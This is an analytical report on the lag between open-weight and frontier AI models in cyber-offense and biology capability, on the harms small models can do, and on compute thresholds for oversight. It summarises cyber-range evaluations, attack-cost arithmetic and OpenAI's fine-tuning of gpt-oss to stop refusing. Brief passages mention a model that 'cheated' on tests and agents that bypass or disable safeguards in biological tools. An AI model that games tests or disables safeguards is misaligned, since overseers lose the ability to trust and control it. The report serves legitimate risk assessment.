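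GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that cheaper models don't get their hacking ability simply by copying stronger ones. It matched Claude Mythos at hacking even though Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected many of its exploits. GLM-5.3 could still have learned general programming from other Claude models and developed the hacking skill from there. If so, blocking dangerous answers would delay labs like Z.ai but not stop them.

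So "follower" describes these companies better than "independent entrant", but only partly. Some also don't fit Christensen's theory for other reasons. K3 isn't a discount product, and Amazon is one of the world's largest companies. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, and it can afford to give the weights away because it also makes money renting out the computers that run them.

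American companies now copy from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, and Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding model, as Fortune reports. Anthropic can close the account of a company that copies Claude, but nobody can cut off a developer that learns from an open-weight model on its own machines. Each capable open-weight release therefore makes new developers less dependent on closed frontier models.

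## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in dangerous capability

Dangerous capabilities in frontier models give advance warning only until other developers can match them. In hacking, most recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind. The evidence best fits a lag that has stayed about the same through 2026, which would mean that people can download most frontier hacking abilities roughly half a year after they first appear. A shrinking lag would soon leave almost no warning, while a growing one would make open-weight models a smaller part of the problem each year.

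### Counting the days

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator finds the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on some test. The lag is the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Measured to the current date instead of Kimi's release, the lag was 93 days on 3 December, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

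The lag at release is therefore a low point. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag grew to about 195 days before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The higher number also matters to an overseer worried about a particular ability, because if that ability was just beyond K3, nobody could download a model that had it until K3.1 Pro arrived, some 195 days after a closed model first had it.

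Nobody can calculate this lag for the newest closed models, because no open-weight model has matched them yet. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched it 4.3 months later, but it isn't obvious whether to record that as the lag for September, when o1-preview came out, or for January, when R1 matched it. The post also says that measured lags tend to be too long. The first model to pass a given score was probably a little lucky, and closed models have more chances to get a lucky score because testers usually run more of them.

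### The British study of July 2026

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own hacking tests to compare two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight are meant for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

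GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

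Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

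V4-Pro is much cheaper than the Opus models, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its costs may have differed.

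A low price can partly make up for a lag in capability. An attacker could try a task 44 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. Suppose, for illustration, that each V4-Pro attempt at a harder task has an independent 2 percent chance of success. The attacker would then have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the advantage is smaller, because harder tasks use more tokens and a model that lacks a skill tends to fail the same way every time. Failed attempts on a real network also risk alerting its owner.

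*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking, and GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall capability. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall capability.

### How the choice of test changes the lag

Kimi K3, by contrast, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far behind at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into an attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading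 American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. The leading models reached the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 didn't reach it on any of them.

On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April, so by that measure K3 was less than four months behind. But the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of ten attempts. K3 did not yet finish more than half the time, so its lag by that measure was still growing. An occasional success is enough for an attacker who can quietly try many networks, but breaking into a particular company requires a more reliable model.

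Tests have disagreed before. In older CAISI results, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5 on Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, slightly above Claude Opus 4's 46.9. On CVE-Bench, which uses real published flaws, gpt-oss scored 42.2 to Opus 4's 66.7. In June 2026, tests by two security companies put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The ExploitBench result came a month later and put GLM-5.2 at about a third of those models' score.

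Estimates of the lag vary most for GLM-5.3, which followed in August. Axios reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5, then two months old. This result suggests almost no lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen benchmarks and mostly measures building exploits. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index but was still 6 to 7 months behind the frontier.

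A third estimate comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models with simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

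CyberGym probably overstates GLM-5.3's ability. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws through practice, and the benchmark uses known flaws, which a model may remember. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that GLM-5.3's memory of the code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so memory inflates scores on both sides and may not change the lag much. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The Epoch AI and Irregular figures are a safer basis for guessing how GLM-5.3 would do on an unfamiliar network.

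Anthropic's analysis, by Fasano and colleagues, implies a lag of about five months, because it treats GLM-5.3 as a match for Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the analysis contrasts GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with Claude's stronger ones, so it partly advertises Claude. Its claim about capability is more credible, since a company usually gains little by announcing that a free model can do what its restricted one does. Anthropic did have something to gain, though, because GLM-5.3's arrival supported its April warning. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

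Anthropic and Epoch AI may disagree about whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, and therefore below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The gap could be large, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Even so, Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 was not harmless.

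### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the next jump

In July AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gives fairly clear evidence that one has. On three new simulated networks with better defences than The Last Ones, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026.

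*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and that Mythos 5 did so in two. Every machine on that network has antivirus software. In a harder version, the attacker starts outside the network with no password. K3.1 Pro completed that version once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42.

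Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and two in ten with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent. Average progress on the easier network was also close, at 20 and 19 steps, which makes a very large difference between the models less likely. K3.1 Pro trailed Mythos 5 by about four and a half months, measured to when Moonshot first offered it through its own service, or nearly five, measured to the release of its weights. Safeguards rarely interfered in tests of open-weight models.

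The result is surprising because Moonshot said it had cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, specifically its ability to write working exploits (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But AISI didn't test exploit writing this time, and an attacker can often get through a network by using weak settings and stolen passwords. K3.1 Pro may well be further behind on a test like ExploitBench than on simulated networks.

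Maier also notes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The two models were tested on different networks, so the results don't directly measure how much that training added. But in July K3 usually stalled halfway through a weakly defended network, and by October K3.1 Pro could sometimes get all the way through a better defended one. If later training accounts for most of this improvement, an open-weight model can catch up after a jump at the frontier without a new pre-training run.

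The closed frontier has since advanced again. The hardest of AISI's three networks, Zero Energy, has no planted way in, and K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 attempts at it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team defended the network, so a real company should be harder to break into.

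GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, can break into a network that the open-weight K3.1 Pro can't, but a general index would have hidden this difference. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had scored above Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. According to Faisal, AISI expects the abilities of today's most advanced closed models to reach open-weight models during 2027.

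### Catching up, keeping pace or falling back

The table lists the lags for models released in 2026, counted from release to release. Some of the closed models are only approximate matches.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General capabilities | 6 months | CAISI |
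| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Over 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's attack scenarios | About 8 months | Pogorelec |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 4.5 to 5 months | Faisal |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days | Raschka |

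The case that open-weight models are catching up rests mostly on AISI's comparison with 2025. AISI's later result doesn't extend that trend, and the institute says the gap has "broadly held" since July. General measures don't show steady narrowing either. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's lags at release show no clear direction: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The case that open-weight models are falling further behind is even weaker, since they took less than five months to match a model that came after one of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

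The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier starts to improve twice as fast and open-weight models stay six months behind, the capability gap will double. The wider gap helps organisations that use the newest closed models to keep their defences up to date, but it doesn't protect unpatched systems, because the capability needed to attack them stays the same.

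GLM-5.3 was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's compute threshold for its upper class of models. If so, a model below the threshold reached that level of hacking ability about half a year after the closed frontier did. None of the models in the table is small, so these lags don't apply to models that run on a laptop.

### Private models and half-hearted tests

Release dates don't show how long a company kept a finished model private. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a frontier company finishes a model three months before announcing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the announcement, the true lag is eight months. Open-weight developers also keep finished models private for a time, which shortens the true lag. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model,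 and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's a week and a half after its announcement. Outsiders don't know how long either company had the finished model before announcing it.

Restricted access complicates measuring the lag. For Mythos Preview, someone could reasonably measure from Anthropic's announcement in April or from the release of a comparable model that the public could use. The choice hardly matters here, because GPT-5.5 came out the same month and did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If companies keep their best models private for longer, the two measurements will diverge. The longer one, from the announcement, describes how much time defenders could have had.

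Weak testing of open-weight models, by contrast, makes the lag look too long. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and probably underestimated them slightly. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version, according to the LessWrong post. A well-funded attacker could also retrain the model for hacking, which none of the 2026 tests tried. The institutes tested American closed models with their safeguards off. That is right for comparing what models can do, but criminals have to use the safeguarded public versions, so the lag may be shorter for them.

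It's hard to say which error is larger. Counting private models could add months to the lag, but nobody outside the companies can check. The hosting and elicitation problems probably shift the estimate by less than that for an ordinary test, but possibly by more for an attacker who spends a lot on retraining.

### Biology

AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. The lag in hacking is a poor guide to the lag in biology, because a developer can train a model to hack by letting it attack simulated networks and automatically checking whether it got in, while checking whether a laboratory procedure works takes longer. Even within general ability, lags vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with an average of about four months on its general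 index.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in biology if a skilled attacker modified it with a budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its researchers trained a copy to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology problems and taught it to search the web more effectively. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was then nearly four months old.

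On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The lag was a little under four months on SecureBio's tests and longer on most of OpenAI's. OpenAI had judged o3 below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, which contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though it published results that others could compare with their own.

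The retrained copy outscored human experts on one written test about biological threats but remained well behind them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain any rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get those models to do.

Developers can try to make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI cut several biology data sets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but this seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that had no such cut. Removing nearly all of the data might have a larger effect.

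These results are out of date, because the models OpenAI compared in 2025 are far weaker than the ones people can download today. A four-month lag between two models below the danger level also doesn't establish how long the lag will be above it. By 2025 OpenAI was treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached its high-risk level in biology. To find out how long open-weight models take to follow, testers would have to repeat for biology what AISI did for hacking, using the same private tests for both kinds of model and retraining the open-weight ones. Without such tests, regulators can't know whether the six-month lag found in hacking also applies to biology.

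## What harm small models can do without frontier capability

Some harms may not require a frontier model. If a model running on a laptop can already write convincing scam emails, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier doesn't matter for this harm, and monitoring the most expensive training runs gives no warning of it.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and argues that rules aimed at expensive models leave serious gaps in the oversight of cheaper ones.

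### Better scores from smaller models

Puri downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that Hooker also used. He averaged each model's results on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average and recorded the size of a fairly small one (the 25th percentile). For an average score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

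The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent, so 35 percent was a modest score even then. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned models to the tests, and that a high score doesn't make a model useful. His figure also measures parameters, not training compute, which may have fallen by much less than tenfold.

### Four simulated campaigns

Puri then estimated how much computing power a criminal would need to repeat four kinds of real attack with small models:

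- a 2015 fraud in which criminals posed as employees of the company Ubiquiti and took over $46 million
- a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum
- phone scams that imitate a relative's voice
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images, based on DeepNude, an app released in 2019

He ran small text, image and voice models on a V100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the A100, and measured the computation each output took. He then estimated the total for campaigns that varied in the number and length of messages and the size of the model, and multiplied his upper estimates by ten to cover steps he had left out, such as researching a victim. Ten V100s would provide more computation than the upper estimate for any campaign. He puts their second-hand price at "mere thousands of dollars".

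For text, ten chips look like more than enough. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each from a 30-billion-parameter model take

2 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

An A100 running at its peak speed would do this in about half an hour. Real text generation runs well below that speed, but the Brexit campaign lasted two weeks, which would leave enough time even for a much slower run.

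This is the compute used to run a model, while the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold counts training compute, so the simulation can't show that the threshold misses these attacks. But based on the earlier arithmetic, nearly all models of this size fall below the threshold.

The simulation also assumes small models do the job well enough, which Puri says nobody has fully proved. That assumption is easier to accept now than when he ran his tests, because he measured text generation with Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023.

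A bigger weakness is that the Ubiquiti thieves and the people behind the Brexit accounts didn't need modern language models. Puri's version of the Ubiquiti fraud also starts after the attacker has broken into the company's email accounts, which leaves out much of the difficulty. For these two campaigns, a small model would mostly save criminals labour.

The evidence is stronger for fake images and voices. DeepNude used a variant of a lightweight image model, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Puri also cites experiments in which people recognised fake faces only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The faces came from a model with under a billion parameters. In another experiment, people recognised fake voices at about the same rate, and some of those voices came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

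### Why a lower limit would be costly

A government could respond by restricting access to much smaller amounts of computing power. Puri estimated the compute behind five ordinary uses of AI to find out what this would disrupt. His figures don't support his conclusion that each use needs more compute than any of the campaigns. The table compares his estimates for the ordinary uses with figures for the two text campaigns, calculated at 2 FLOP per parameter per token from the ranges he gives.

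| Task | Compute (trillion FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to one company | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Brexit posts | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 staff | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects for four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
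| Training a system that recommends adverts | 1 million to 10 million |

The call centre needs less compute than either text campaign, and so does email screening by Puri's figure. But he seems to have miscalculated, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and getting 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. The corrected figure is about 10,000 trillion FLOP, still only at the bottom of the range for the Brexit posts.

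A weaker form of his policy conclusion still holds. Harmful and ordinary uses overlap in how much compute they need, so a limit low enough to stop the Brexit posts would also stop a biologist from predicting a few hundred protein shapes. Training thresholds have the same problem. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover an enormous number of harmless ones.

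### Persuasion by small models

Disinformation is the kind of campaign for which researchers have best tested whether small models are good enough. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message written by a model, a message written by a person, or no message. The two frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

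Across all 24 models, size did matter. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters added 1.26 points. A tenfold larger model would therefore gain

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

This is half the average effect, so Hackenburg and colleagues understate the overall trend when they describe frontier models as "barely more persuasive". But much of the trend seems to come from the smallest models, which often wrote incoherently or strayed off the topic. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, the effect of size was no longer significant. A 7-billion-parameter model that reliably stays on topic may have most of the persuasive power available in a single message.

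In this experiment, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people. Puri cites the published version as showing that 7-billion-parameter models were more persuasive than a human control group, but that group read nothing. The experiment supports the claim that a small model can write political messages about as well as a person, which makes propaganda cheaper but not necessarily more effective.

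Special training can make small models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B in political conversations from about 6 points to 9, at least matching GPT-4o. However, the method relied on a version of GPT-4o, tuned on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict which replies would change people's minds. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a 2-billion-parameter model that was tuned to attract engagement and beat GPT-4o at writing posts that spread through a social network. The review also mentions a 7-billion-parameter model that was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasive it was when told to.

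### Specialised biological models

The small models that matter most in biology are specialized tools, not chatbots. Some design proteins that bind to a chosen target, or small molecules that might work as drugs. Others use a virus's genetic sequence to predict properties such as how easily it spreads or whether drugs will work against it. Researchers build these models to develop medicines and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

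Biological AI models take little compute to train. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly from universities and mostly with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where Epoch AI could estimate training compute, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest run used a tenth of the EU's upper threshold. Many of these models would have fallen below the former American threshold of 10^23 for biological models. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI thinks these models depend more on data than on compute, and it adds that compute may matter even less for abilities someone could misuse.

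RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", the highest level of concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source, which would be eight of the 13 Red tools.

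Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 percent of the frontier language models in its database, but only 1.4 percent of the specialised biology models. Evo 2 is a large model of DNA sequences, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Someone with the weights could restore part of what is missing, as with the hacking data that Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

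A tool can be rated Red without being able to produce a weapon. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) describes steady but incremental progress up to the spring. Biological models still struggled to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their training data, and it remained difficult to turn a computer design into a working organism. She also reports that specialized tools beat large general biology models at specific tasks. This supports the idea that dangerous biological ability need not appear first in the biggest model, though that ability is still limited.

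Expertise is another barrier, and frontier models could lower it. A user must choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and interpret technical results. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents, language models that can operate software, can already do the first steps. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such agents could let novices use these tools and help experts design worse threats than they could alone. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools.

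Testing a frontier agent and the tools separately could miss the danger of using them together. A regulator can ask a frontier company to test the combination. But the tool may come from a university laboratory that no frontier rule covers, and the agent may eventually be an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

### Giving small models the flaws that Mythos found

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described some of the software flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. Within days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested much cheaper models on the same flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried found the FreeBSD flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

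The models had a great deal of help. Mythos had to search a large body of code, but Fort gave these models only the short faulty function and told them which value came from the network. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes that security company's own version of the test, which used three frontier models and two large open ones.

| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
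| Fort, FreeBSD | The faulty function and an explanation of its role | All 8 models found the flaw |
| Fort, OpenBSD | The faulty function, with hints | 1 of 8 fully explained the flaw |
| Fort, FreeBSD after repair | The repaired function | 1 of 7 consistently called it safe |
| Semgrep, both flaws | The whole file | No fully correct answer in 80 attempts |
| Semgrep, both flaws | The faulty function alone | Better, but unreliable |

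The third row greatly weakens the evidence in the first. gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw every time, in three runs on the faulty code and three on the repaired code, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and with about 120 billion total parameters, it is not small in the sense used here. Repaired code closely resembles the faulty version, though, so the models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

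Semgrep's results show that finding a flaw in a whole file is much harder than recognising one in a few lines of code. They don't show that frontier models are better at searching, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed on whole files too. Fort replies that ordinary software can narrow the search by feeding a cheap model one function at a time. Semgrep and Fort's company both sell security tools that work with a choice of models, so each has a reason to play down the importance of any single model.

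SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* offers some support for Fort's idea. It describes an open-weight model with about 3 billion active parameters that reviewed two applications on a Mac laptop and, with the right supporting software, reported about as many security problems as frontier models did. But its findings may not have been as accurate or serious as theirs.

A criminal also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Fort asked the models how they would do this, and several proposed plausible methods, but he didn't give them tools or run any of their ideas. He accepts that Mythos is probably more capable than the others at this step. No small model broke into a computer by itself in any of these tests. The attacks in the previous section came from much larger open-weight models.

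### Widespread harm and rare catastrophe

The harm that small models have been shown to do is mostly moderate and spread across many people, while frontier rules mainly target single catastrophes. Under California's law, a single incident in which nobody is hurt must cause $1 billion in damage to count as catastrophic. The Ubiquiti fraud, for example, cost less than a twentieth of that. By the FBI's count, American victims lost $2.9 billion to the same type of fraud in 2023, but in thousands of separate crimes. Together, such crimes can do more harm than a single disaster and still fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

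Not every AI-assisted scam is a failure of frontier rules. Early warning is unnecessary for an ability that criminals already have, and banks, phone companies and the police can do more about fraud than an agency that tests new models. Puri himself favours measures such as scam detection and public education alongside tests of what models can do.

He also argues that an attacker might need very little compute to design a deadly pathogen. His simulations don't test this, since all four campaigns involve fraud, fake media or propaganda. The pathogen argument is the more serious challenge to frontier rules, because a pathogen could cause the kind of catastrophe those rules are meant to prevent. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and government testers now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack using AI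 as a credible concern.

The evidence so far suggests that the danger comes more from specialised biological tools, perhaps operated by a capable agent, than from small chatbots. Lowering a compute threshold would do little about those tools. RAND recommended in August that governments and companies protect the riskiest tools and datasets directly and make it harder to obtain the materials for a weapon, as reported in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

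## Where the threshold for oversight could sit

Governments could choose which AI models to oversee in several ways besides setting one high threshold for training compute. They could lower the threshold, let it rise with the largest training run, test what models can do, or consider the developer's size. They could also set separate thresholds for fields such as biology, or require checks before a developer publishes a model's weights. All of these options miss some models, and covering more models costs more, so it helps to have a rough way to judge when one more is worth covering.

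### When it pays to cover another model

Covering a model makes sense if the harm that oversight is likely to prevent is worth more than the oversight costs:

p × r × H > c

Here p is the chance that the model would contribute to serious harm without oversight, r is the chance that oversight would prevent that harm, H is the size of the harm in dollars, and c is the cost of overseeing one model. Suppose that p is 1 percent, r is 20 percent, H is $1 billion and c is $500,000 (all invented). Then

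0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000,000,000 = $2,000,000

The expected benefit is four times the cost, so coverage is worthwhile. If the model instead comes from a foreign company that has already published the weights, r might be only 1 percent, because the company can ignore the regulator and couldn't recall the copies even if it wanted to. The expected benefit then falls to $100,000, a fifth of the cost. The model is as dangerous as before, but the regulator can do much less about it. With these values, coverage is worthwhile only if r is above 5 percent.

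Substitutes also lower r. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. If a criminal can download another model that is just as good, overseeing the first one prevents very little.

The result also depends heavily on H, which could be trillions of dollars for a pandemic. If H is $1 trillion, coverage is worth its cost even with r at 1 percent, as long as p is above 1 in 20,000.

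This test is weak because nobody knows p. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how other industries set limits on risk. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for a rule like that, and a company bound by a risk limit would have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute to choose which models to examine and capability tests to decide which ones need more safeguards. Risk estimates would only help to set the pass mark for those tests. The inequality is similarly useful for comparing options, but not for deciding about a particular model.

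### A lower fixed number

The simplest change is to lower the compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI's governance team, has three limits:

- **10^24 FLOP:** Nobody may train a model with more than this.
- **10^22 FLOP:** Developers must declare training runs between this and 10^24, get approval for them and accept monitoring, which can include inspectors looking at the training data.
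- **10^23 FLOP:** Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further.

The upper limit is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments might be able to prevent large changes to them. This limit is much stricter than the EU's one-third rule, but it too would let people remove a model's safeguards.

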